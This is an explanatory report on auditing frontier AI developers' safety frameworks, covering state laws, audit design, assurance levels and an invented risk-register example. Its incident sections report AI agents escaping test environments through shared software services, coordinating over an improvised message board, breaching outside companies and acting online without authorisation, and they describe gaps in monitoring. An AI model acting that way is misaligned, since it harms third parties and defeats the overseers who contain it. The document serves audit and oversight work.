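Both reviews also depend on what companies choose to publish, so a developer with good private records but a thin framework will score badly. Detailed promises can score well even if the developer breaks them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official statements were true, and it couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not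 its quality. A score of 41 per cent for risk treatment therefore doesn't mean that 41 per cent of a developer's risks have a recorded mitigation, or that 41 per cent of the mitigations are in place.

### Duties to publish, to follow and to be audited

If the law requires a developer to publish a framework, anyone can check the developer's website against the statute. If the law requires the developer to follow that framework, its promises become part of what the law requires, but checking whether it has kept them takes evidence from inside the company. The developer has to let an outsider do that check only if the law requires an audit.

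| Law or agreement | From when | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Have an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Supply it to the EU's AI Office | Signatories undertake to carry out mitigations | Internal audit, with external auditors "where appropriate" |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No, but a state centre will help review frameworks |
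| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registry due in 2027; registration compulsory from January 2029 | No | No | No; they regulate the auditors |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and allowed fines for breaching them from 2 August 2026. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, to base development and release decisions on them, and to assign responsibility for each part of the work. Measure 8.1 of the Code also calls for an assurance role, such as a head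 of internal audit, to report to the board on whether the risk processes are adequate, which goes beyond checking compliance with procedures.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations, how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and who ensures that all this is done. These items cover most of the fields of a register, but at the level of policy, so a developer could satisfy them without listing any current risks. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't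 make clear what counts as a single violation. If a company released a model without three promised safeguards, a court might find one violation or three.

New York's RAISE Act has similar framework requirements. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must register with the state by 1 January 2027. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will enforce the law and review the frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate AI systems independently. Developers will therefore face some outside scrutiny, although the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

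The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the three states' laws. Only Illinois also requires an audit. Under section 10(d) of SB 315, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to Tam's law-firm briefing, *United States*, these audits begin in 2028. If the first audits cover 2027, developers will need to keep test logs, approvals and old versions of their frameworks from the day the law takes effect.

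As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the audit clause doesn't specify whether assurance must be limited or reasonable. Readers of the first Illinois audits should therefore check the level of assurance before reading the conclusion.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But from 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an audit of the safeguards in a framework would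 probably be covered.

AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or taking an engagement in which an interest could impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. A firm that helped write a developer's framework therefore probably could not audit it. The auditor must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

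The law also requires the report to give the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, the limits of the audit, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and a signed statement of compliance. An auditor could meet these requirements with a finding in the form used for the missile programme. The missing test result would appear under the results, the change to the risk board's papers under the remedies, and the lack of an independent probability estimate under the limits.

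SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, who must show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives developers a reason to volunteer, although nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it. The state must also let auditors reuse earlier work, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, where its requirements are substantially similar.

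An executive order of 18 September brought some of these deadlines forward. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027, so a firm that plans to register would need to confirm the date with the California Government Operations Agency. The order also called for advice on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices to check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations on 18 November. They include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, but the legislature would have to act before they became duties.

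The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that never appointed an auditor would not break the law. Bills in Congress would make independent audits compulsory, but Tam reports that none has become law.

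### When the law's criterion is the developer's own framework

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. An auditor therefore faces the usual difficulties of using a company's own policy as a criterion, complicated further because a broken promise may now lead to a fine. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Anthropic, for example, separates what it will do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and an audit of compliance would cover only its own commitments.

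Some existing clauses would be hard to breach. Under xAI's framework, the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, so a bad test result need not prevent a release. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to security levels from RAND, a US research institute, but adopts the goals and principles of those levels rather than the specific measures. Principles are harder to check than specific measures, because two auditors may disagree about whether a company has met a principle.

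OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards to account for risks that other developers' models already create. If it does so, it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers', and avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI published the acknowledgement. Comparing its safeguards with a competitor's would require information the competitor may not share, and estimating the effect on overall risk would be harder still.

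The frameworks also define catastrophe differently. The three state laws refer to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's compliance framework uses similar figures. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 200 people could therefore count as catastrophic under state law but fall below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework targets. To test whether the list of risks is complete, an auditor should look for risks in that gap and check whether another document covers them.

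Older versions of a developer's framework also matter. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. If a developer removes a promise in June and releases a model in July, an auditor who tests the release against the current framework will find no exception. The auditor can still report when the promise was removed, who approved the change and what reason they gave.

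Illinois's reference to generally accepted auditing standards may help with vague promises, since auditors usually have to check that their criteria are suitable. OpenAI's framework says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the company wouldn't say what test result is sufficient, the auditor could report that clause as untestable, and the state would learn that no one can show that the company has broken one of its central promises.

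## Planning an audit of a frontier AI developer

Planning an audit of a frontier AI developer means deciding who will do the work, what it will cover, how often the auditors will return and what they may see. These choices affect one another. An outside firm, however independent, can't establish whether a developer's safeguards work in practice if it can't read the developer's incident reports. State laws leave most of these choices open, and Illinois is so far the only state that will require a yearly outside audit.

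### Who does the audit

One option is to build the audit function inside the company, as Schuett (2023) recommends in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He describes the auditors' role using the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide up risk management. At an AI developer, the engineers who build and release models would be the first line and would own the risks. Risk, security and compliance staff would be the second line, helping the engineers and challenging them. Internal auditors would be the third line. They would take no part in building models and would report to the board rather than to senior managers.

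Schuett expects internal auditors to find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of current risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. On Ajax, quarterly reports omitted crew injuries for about eight months. An auditor who reported separately to the board might have revealed the omission. Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on the skill of individual auditors. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but nobody appears to have measured its effect at a frontier AI developer.

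A company can also outsource some or all of this work. Gomez and colleagues compare the options. In-house auditors know the systems and keep sensitive material within the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and has auditing experience, but it knows less about the company, which must send it sensitive material. In a mixed arrangement, the company employs a head of internal audit, who plans the work, reports to the board and brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour this arrangement as the most flexible. A developer can change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house function by 2024.

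Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they propose that independent organisations verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Internal and external audits are compatible, because an internal auditor works for the board and an external one can also report to the public.

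Outside auditors may still depend on the company for money. Even if their fee doesn't depend on what they find, they may soften a finding to win the next contract or keep their access. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees is usually considered a threat to its independence. There are few frontier developers, and a specialist firm with six equal clients would still get 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

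At least one reviewer has published an unwelcome conclusion. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access, so criticism needn't end the relationship. But METR had raised about $71 million in commitments by August, and a firm that depended on audit fees might have been more cautious.

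### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but is based inside the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic's first large arrangement, with METR, began in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level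 access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

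OpenAI announced four partners in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrow:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect this, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
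- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of it checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit of recorded mitigations would have to check this. The work also leaves out internal incidents, which METR had asked to examine. That seriously limits its scope, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

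Critics also say assessors have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

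Employees may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an auditor at OpenAI should ask for written protection for anyone who gives an interview.

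Auditors are also in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that something important will go unread. However, METR reported in October that two people, one each from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This supports using small teams for narrow tests, but Krell's concern about what they leave out remains. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics and combining specialist firms, but nobody has yet tried any of these on the scale required.

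### Model, systems or governance

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels. Suppose the risk is that criminals use a model to attack hospital computers. A model-level audit tests whether the model can do this and whether its filters stop it. A system-level audit covers the technology and staff around the model, such as the monitoring that should detect an attacker and the security that protects the model weights. A governance-level audit examines who approved the release, what they knew and whether they had the authority to approve it.

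Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger. They also need the scarcest experts and can delay a release, and their findings go out of date fastest because users keep finding new ways around the model's filters. Governance-level audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company with good committees can still have bad technology. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had a risk register and written incident policies, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities it had left unpatched.

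An accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens. An auditor may test the public model while staff use a more dangerous one internally, or the company may change a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Strong controls on customers' access are little use if someone can steal the weights and run the model without those controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its use of computing hardware, because unexplained use may reveal an undisclosed training run.

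Few auditors would have the resources to examine everything. Gomez and colleagues describe a less demanding approach, in which the auditor picks a serious risk, maps how it could lead to harm and audits the controls along that path. Their example for cyberattacks has five controls: the test of the model's hacking ability, the filter, the monitoring, the incident response and the release decision. The auditor still needs a full list of models before choosing what to audit.

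The sample register that Gomez and colleagues offer for this planning would need more fields before auditors could use it to audit mitigations. It has fields for each risk's rating, trend and date of last assessment, but none for an owner or mitigation. Three of the five risks listed have no assessment date, including weapons development, which has the joint-highest rating and is getting worse.

### How often

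The leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so a yearly audit would miss at least two releases. Threats can change just as fast. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, with more frequent audits only for the riskiest areas or the months after an incident. Auditing everything more often would exhaust the staff who answer the auditors' questions. If something unexpected happens, a quick review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Software can check some controls continuously, but the software also needs auditing, and Gomez and colleagues call continuous checking the least mature option. The audit plan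 is easy to revise, and they advise doing so at least quarterly.

Developers racing to release models will object to delay. The sample audit plan from Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to the tests of hacking ability. If these are person-days, five auditors would need four weeks, about a quarter of the time between releases. Auditors could shorten the delay by examining the testing method between releases, so that they only have to check the new results before each release. No one has yet tested whether a developer would hold a release for even that long.

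Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the model version, settings and safeguards that each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse if any of them changes materially. Readers could then tell when a finding no longer applies. Auditors haven't yet agreed how large a change to a model should count as material.

### What auditors may see

The strength of a conclusion depends on the evidence available. Gomez and colleagues sort a developer's information into four kinds.

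| Kind | Examples | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | A sound plan, and any view of who decides |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documents | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, raw test results, logs | Direct evidence of how models and security behave |

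A company can provide the first two kinds and appear very open while withholding what an auditor needs to check that staff carried out a mitigation. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This evidence is useful, but most of it was the company's own account of its work.

Leaks are the main reason to restrict access, because stolen weights could let an attacker run the model without safeguards. In a tiered system, auditors who check policies and approvals use ordinary company accounts, and only technical specialists handle the most sensitive material. The specialists work in a clean room, a closed computer environment that records everything they do and blocks outside network access, copying and screen capture. A company can also limit how long an auditor has access and how many queries they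 can make, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo inspect the hidden reasoning of two models.

Attackers also target auditors. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and, separately, probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Clean rooms, which other industries have used for years, would reduce what such attackers could take. Newer tools let each side keep its secrets during a test, but have so far run only on small, undeployed AI systems.

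The clean room should also protect the auditor's secrets, because developers who can watch the tests or keep the questions can train the next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, much as auditors of a risk register count an untestable entry as an exception.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

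Brundage and colleagues combine duration, access and depth into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The conclusions below adapt their examples to one mitigation, a filter meant to block requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks of testing, we found no reliable way past the filter" | A more skilled attacker might succeed; staff may not follow the documents |
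| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, sample logs, decision records, incident history and interviews | "We reproduced the company's filter tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model" | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data, computing records and relevant staff | "The filter was on in every major public deployment, and we found no undisclosed large training run" | Tampered monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
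| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | "Nobody ran the model publicly without the filter, even allowing for attempts to deceive us" | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and people in some professions wouldn't call the work an audit. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could properly test whether staff carried out a mitigation. At that level, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and check that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

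At AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 is meant for parties with little reason to trust each other, such as the United States and China verifying a safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though all these figures are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. METR has much of the access at Anthropic that AAL-2 requires, but its work there can't qualify as AAL-3 while it is denied access to the models' architecture.

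An audit rated "Limited" on this scale may not meet the international standard for limited assurance, so the report should name the standard as well as the AAL. At any level, the conclusion covers only the question the auditors asked.

### A plan for an invented developer

Larch, an invented company, releases a new model every four months, with the next due in June 2027. On 31 December 2026 its risk register has 90 open risks, 12 of them rated severe. The board wants to know whether the mitigations for those 12 exist, whether staff carried them out and whether they work. The planned audit would take seven people eight weeks, or 280 person-days. At an assumed $3,500 per person-day it would cost $980,000, close to the estimate for AAL-2.

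| Item | Audit plan for Larch |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Larch's safety framework and risk procedure, in the versions in force from July to December 2026 |
| Auditors | The head of internal audit, two of her staff and four outside specialists, none of whom worked on the safeguards in the past 12 months |
| Appointment | The board's audit committee hires the outside firm for three years at a fixed fee, whatever it finds |
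| Coverage | The 12 severe risks, across public and internal models; the other 78 risks are outside the audit |
| Work | Planning and a full list of models, 25 days; release decisions and risk acceptances, 40; security, monitoring and incident response, 80; repeat tests of hacking and biology safeguards, 100; reporting and follow-up, 35 |
| Dates | 18 January to 12 March 2027, then a short check of new test results before the June release |
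| Access | All seven can read policies, decisions and incident records and interview any employee in private; the four specialists examine weights and raw test results in a clean room that Larch can't observe |
| Assurance | AAL-2; reasonable assurance on whether staff recorded and carried out the mitigations, limited assurance on whether they worked |
| Refused access | The auditors list every refusal and count an entry they can't test as an exception |
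| Publication | The board receives the full report and the public a summary; Larch can correct facts and redact customer data or security details, but can't remove a finding |
| Expiry | Conclusions about a model lapse when Larch replaces it, changes a filter or gives it new tools; those about governance lapse after a year |
| Reserve | 40 further days for a quick review if a serious incident occurs |

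## Testing a frontier AI developer's risk entries

Entry 23 in Larch's register, one of the 12 severe risks in the planned audit, is the risk that an AI agent under test reaches systems outside the test environment. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Larch tests how well its models can hack by giving agents hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off, so it relies heavily on the test environment to contain them. The figures for Larch are invented, but agents at several real developers reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

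### Entry 23 and its three mitigations

| Field | Entry 23 on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk statement | If an agent under test reaches a system outside its test environment, then it may copy or damage another organisation's data, and Larch will have to suspend testing and delay its June release |
| Models | The current public model and an internal research model, with version numbers |
| Owner | The head of test infrastructure, by name |
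| Rating before mitigation | 4, 5 (high) |
| Treatment | Mitigate |
| Mitigations | Isolation, monitoring, and authority to stop a run; all three "complete" |
| Current rating | 1, 5 (moderate), lowered on 30 November |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Chief safety officer, 2 December |
| Last review | 14 December |

Larch uses the Defense Department's grid but calls any risk with a consequence of 5 severe, so this one stays among the 12 whatever its likelihood. The entry would pass a completeness check. It also gives each mitigation a test of completion:

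- **Isolation:** no connection attempt from inside a test environment reaches an outside system.
- **Monitoring:** software reads the agent's reasoning and actions in every run, and flags at least 95 per cent of staged attempts to get out.
- **Authority to stop:** the on-call engineer can stop any run without asking anyone, and must do so within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless it proves false.

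The auditors look for evidence that the risk owner didn't prepare.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the environments isolated? | Cloud bills and supplier contracts, to find every environment; connection attempts from inside each one | Confirmed in 9 of 12 |
| Does the monitor cover every run? | The scheduling system's list of runs from July to December, matched to the monitor's log | 204,000 of 240,000 (85%) |
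| Does it notice attempts to get out? | 60 harmless attempts staged by the specialists | 52 flagged (87%) |
| Do engineers act in time? | Alert log, paging records and private interviews | In 11 of 14 severe alerts |

The owner's list has ten environments, all of which passed Larch's isolation test in August. The specialists find that one of the ten can reach the internet indirectly, through a server that supplies agents with software and can also fetch web pages. Larch had tested only direct connections. The cloud bill shows an eleventh environment, which an engineer built in October from an old template with internet access switched on. The twelfth belongs to a contractor, whose contract gives Larch no right to inspect it. The auditors count it as an exception but describe it as untested, not as open.

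Those three environments handled 84,000 runs, or 35 per cent of the total, so "9 of 12" overstates the isolation. The monitor didn't cover two of them, the October environment and the contractor's, which account for all 36,000 unmonitored runs. If gaps in isolation and monitoring were independent, about 5 per cent of runs (0.35 × 0.15), or 12,600, would have had neither protection. Nearly three times as many had neither, because Larch adds environments to both checks by hand and left out the same two.

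The monitor also misses more attempts than the entry allows. If it caught 95 per cent, the chance of it missing eight or more out of 60 would be about 1 per cent. Across all runs, including those it doesn't cover, it would flag about 74 per cent of attempts (0.85 × 0.87), assuming they were equally common in every environment.

The slowest of the three late responses took six hours, because the engineer waited for a research lead to approve the stop. The procedure doesn't require approval, but two of the five on-call engineers thought it did. In an unannounced drill, another engineer stopped a run in nine minutes. The drill shows that the stop command works, but the real alerts are better evidence of whether engineers use it.

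### The finding and the conclusion it permits

The auditors write:

**Larch rates the escape of an agent under test as unlikely, although none of the three recorded mitigations has met its completion test.** Version 6 of Larch's risk procedure allows an owner to lower a rating only when every mitigation has met its test. On 31 December, entry 23 listed all three as complete. We confirmed isolation in 9 of 12 environments. Two others had a route to the internet, and we could not inspect the last, which a contractor runs. Network logs show no agent using either open route in 60,000 runs. The contractor kept no such logs, so we do not know whether an agent got out during its 24,000 runs. The monitor covered 85 per cent of runs between July and December. It flagged 52 of our 60 staged attempts (87 per cent), below the required 95 per cent. Engineers met the 30-minute limit for 11 of 14 severe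 alerts. These gaps arose because Larch lists its environments by hand, tests only direct connections, and has not made clear to all on-call engineers that they can stop a run alone. The chief safety officer therefore accepted the residual risk based on a rating that the evidence did not support. The owner should restore the likelihood rating to 4 now. Larch should obtain the right to inspect the contractor's environment, and should suspend hacking tests there and in the two open environments until it has confirmed that all three are isolated and monitored. It should also correct the monitor's misses, take its list of environments from the cloud bill and contracts, and brief every on-call engineer.

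The auditors can write this conclusion on whether staff recorded and carried out the mitigations: "In our opinion, Larch recorded mitigations for entry 23 but had not fully carried them out by 31 December 2026."

The plan called for only limited assurance that the mitigations work, but the auditors can't give even that a clean conclusion because of the eight missed attempts, so they report the shortfall. They can't conclude that an agent has escaped, or that the nine isolated environments would stop a more capable model from escaping.

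### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

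Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had an entry like number 23, but the company had at least recognised the danger. Its technical report lists the risks that its network controls addressed, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and too little visibility of what a model did on the network. OpenAI had also tested the environment's isolation, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). It hasn't published who owned the risk or how it rated the remaining risk.

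An audit would have been least likely to catch the isolation failure. OpenAI blocked direct internet access, but the agents got out through a shared service that supplied software, using previously unknown flaws. An auditor who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong. A careful auditor might have asked why so many supposedly separate agents shared one service and one set of credentials, but finding the flaws would have taken a skilled attacker.

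The gap in monitoring was much easier to find. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. An auditor could have found this by comparing a list of test runs with the monitor's log. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting this behaviour.

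OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This was a decision to accept a risk, so an auditor would ask who approved it and what protection replaced those safeguards. The public reports don't name an approver.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert led responders to the message board again on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, while the leaders handling the response still didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. An auditor reading the alert log that week could have asked what rule the 27 June decision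 was based on and who had the authority to overrule it.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. Even a 30-minute limit may be slow. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that average rate, agents would take nearly 150 actions in half an hour.

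An auditor following up on OpenAI's plan should also check which parts are finished. OpenAI's "Changes made" section includes tools that the company "is developing". METR's August investigation didn't cover the planned fixes, and its later test of OpenAI's monitoring covered only one part of them.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and identified three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found all three cases by the next. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed at the company for about three months. The two affected organisations that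 Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either.

The models' instructions said they had no internet access (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). They did have access, because an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm, was set up incorrectly. An auditor could probably have found this by trying to open a web page from inside the environment. It isn't clear what Anthropic had recorded about isolation beforehand, or whether its contract allowed such a check. The company now treats the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). If Anthropic keeps a register, the entry should name an owner at Anthropic rather than at Irregular.

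In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's reply indicated that its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. An auditor could test whether those systems detect an escape by staging one without warning the monitoring team.

In a fourth Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a hacking test. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both episodes. A register entry for a test of this kind needs a different mitigation, such as a network-enforced list of permitted sites.

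Anthropic also disclosed a plainer failure to carry out a recorded mitigation. Its filters for blocking help with building biological weapons didn't run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Comparing each product's filter log with its conversation log would have exposed the gap, just as matching two lists exposed Larch's.

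Much less is known about the other two companies. Axios reports that Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but that account doesn't describe what safeguards Meta had recorded or why they failed. Google doesn't appear to have reported a similar incident. Anthropic hadn't either until it searched its transcripts, so an auditor at Google would want to know whether the company has done a similar search and how many runs it covered.

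All four companies had at least considered a related risk, because they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside them could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly do so on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies deserve some credit for taking part, since any of them could have left the process without anyone outside knowing, but their participation doesn't show what any of them then wrote in a risk register.

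### Risks nobody has identified

Auditors can't test a mitigation for a danger that nobody has imagined. An entry about agents reaching the internet would not have prepared OpenAI for hundreds of agents dividing up the work of an attack. One of METR's investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild".

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the difficulties at each stage from planning to mitigation and sorts them into three kinds: experts disagree on the science, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to apply methods that everyone accepts. Larch's forgotten environments are of the third kind, so the auditors can report them as ordinary exceptions. But the auditors can't fault Larch for failing to settle how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do, because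 experts don't yet agree on this.

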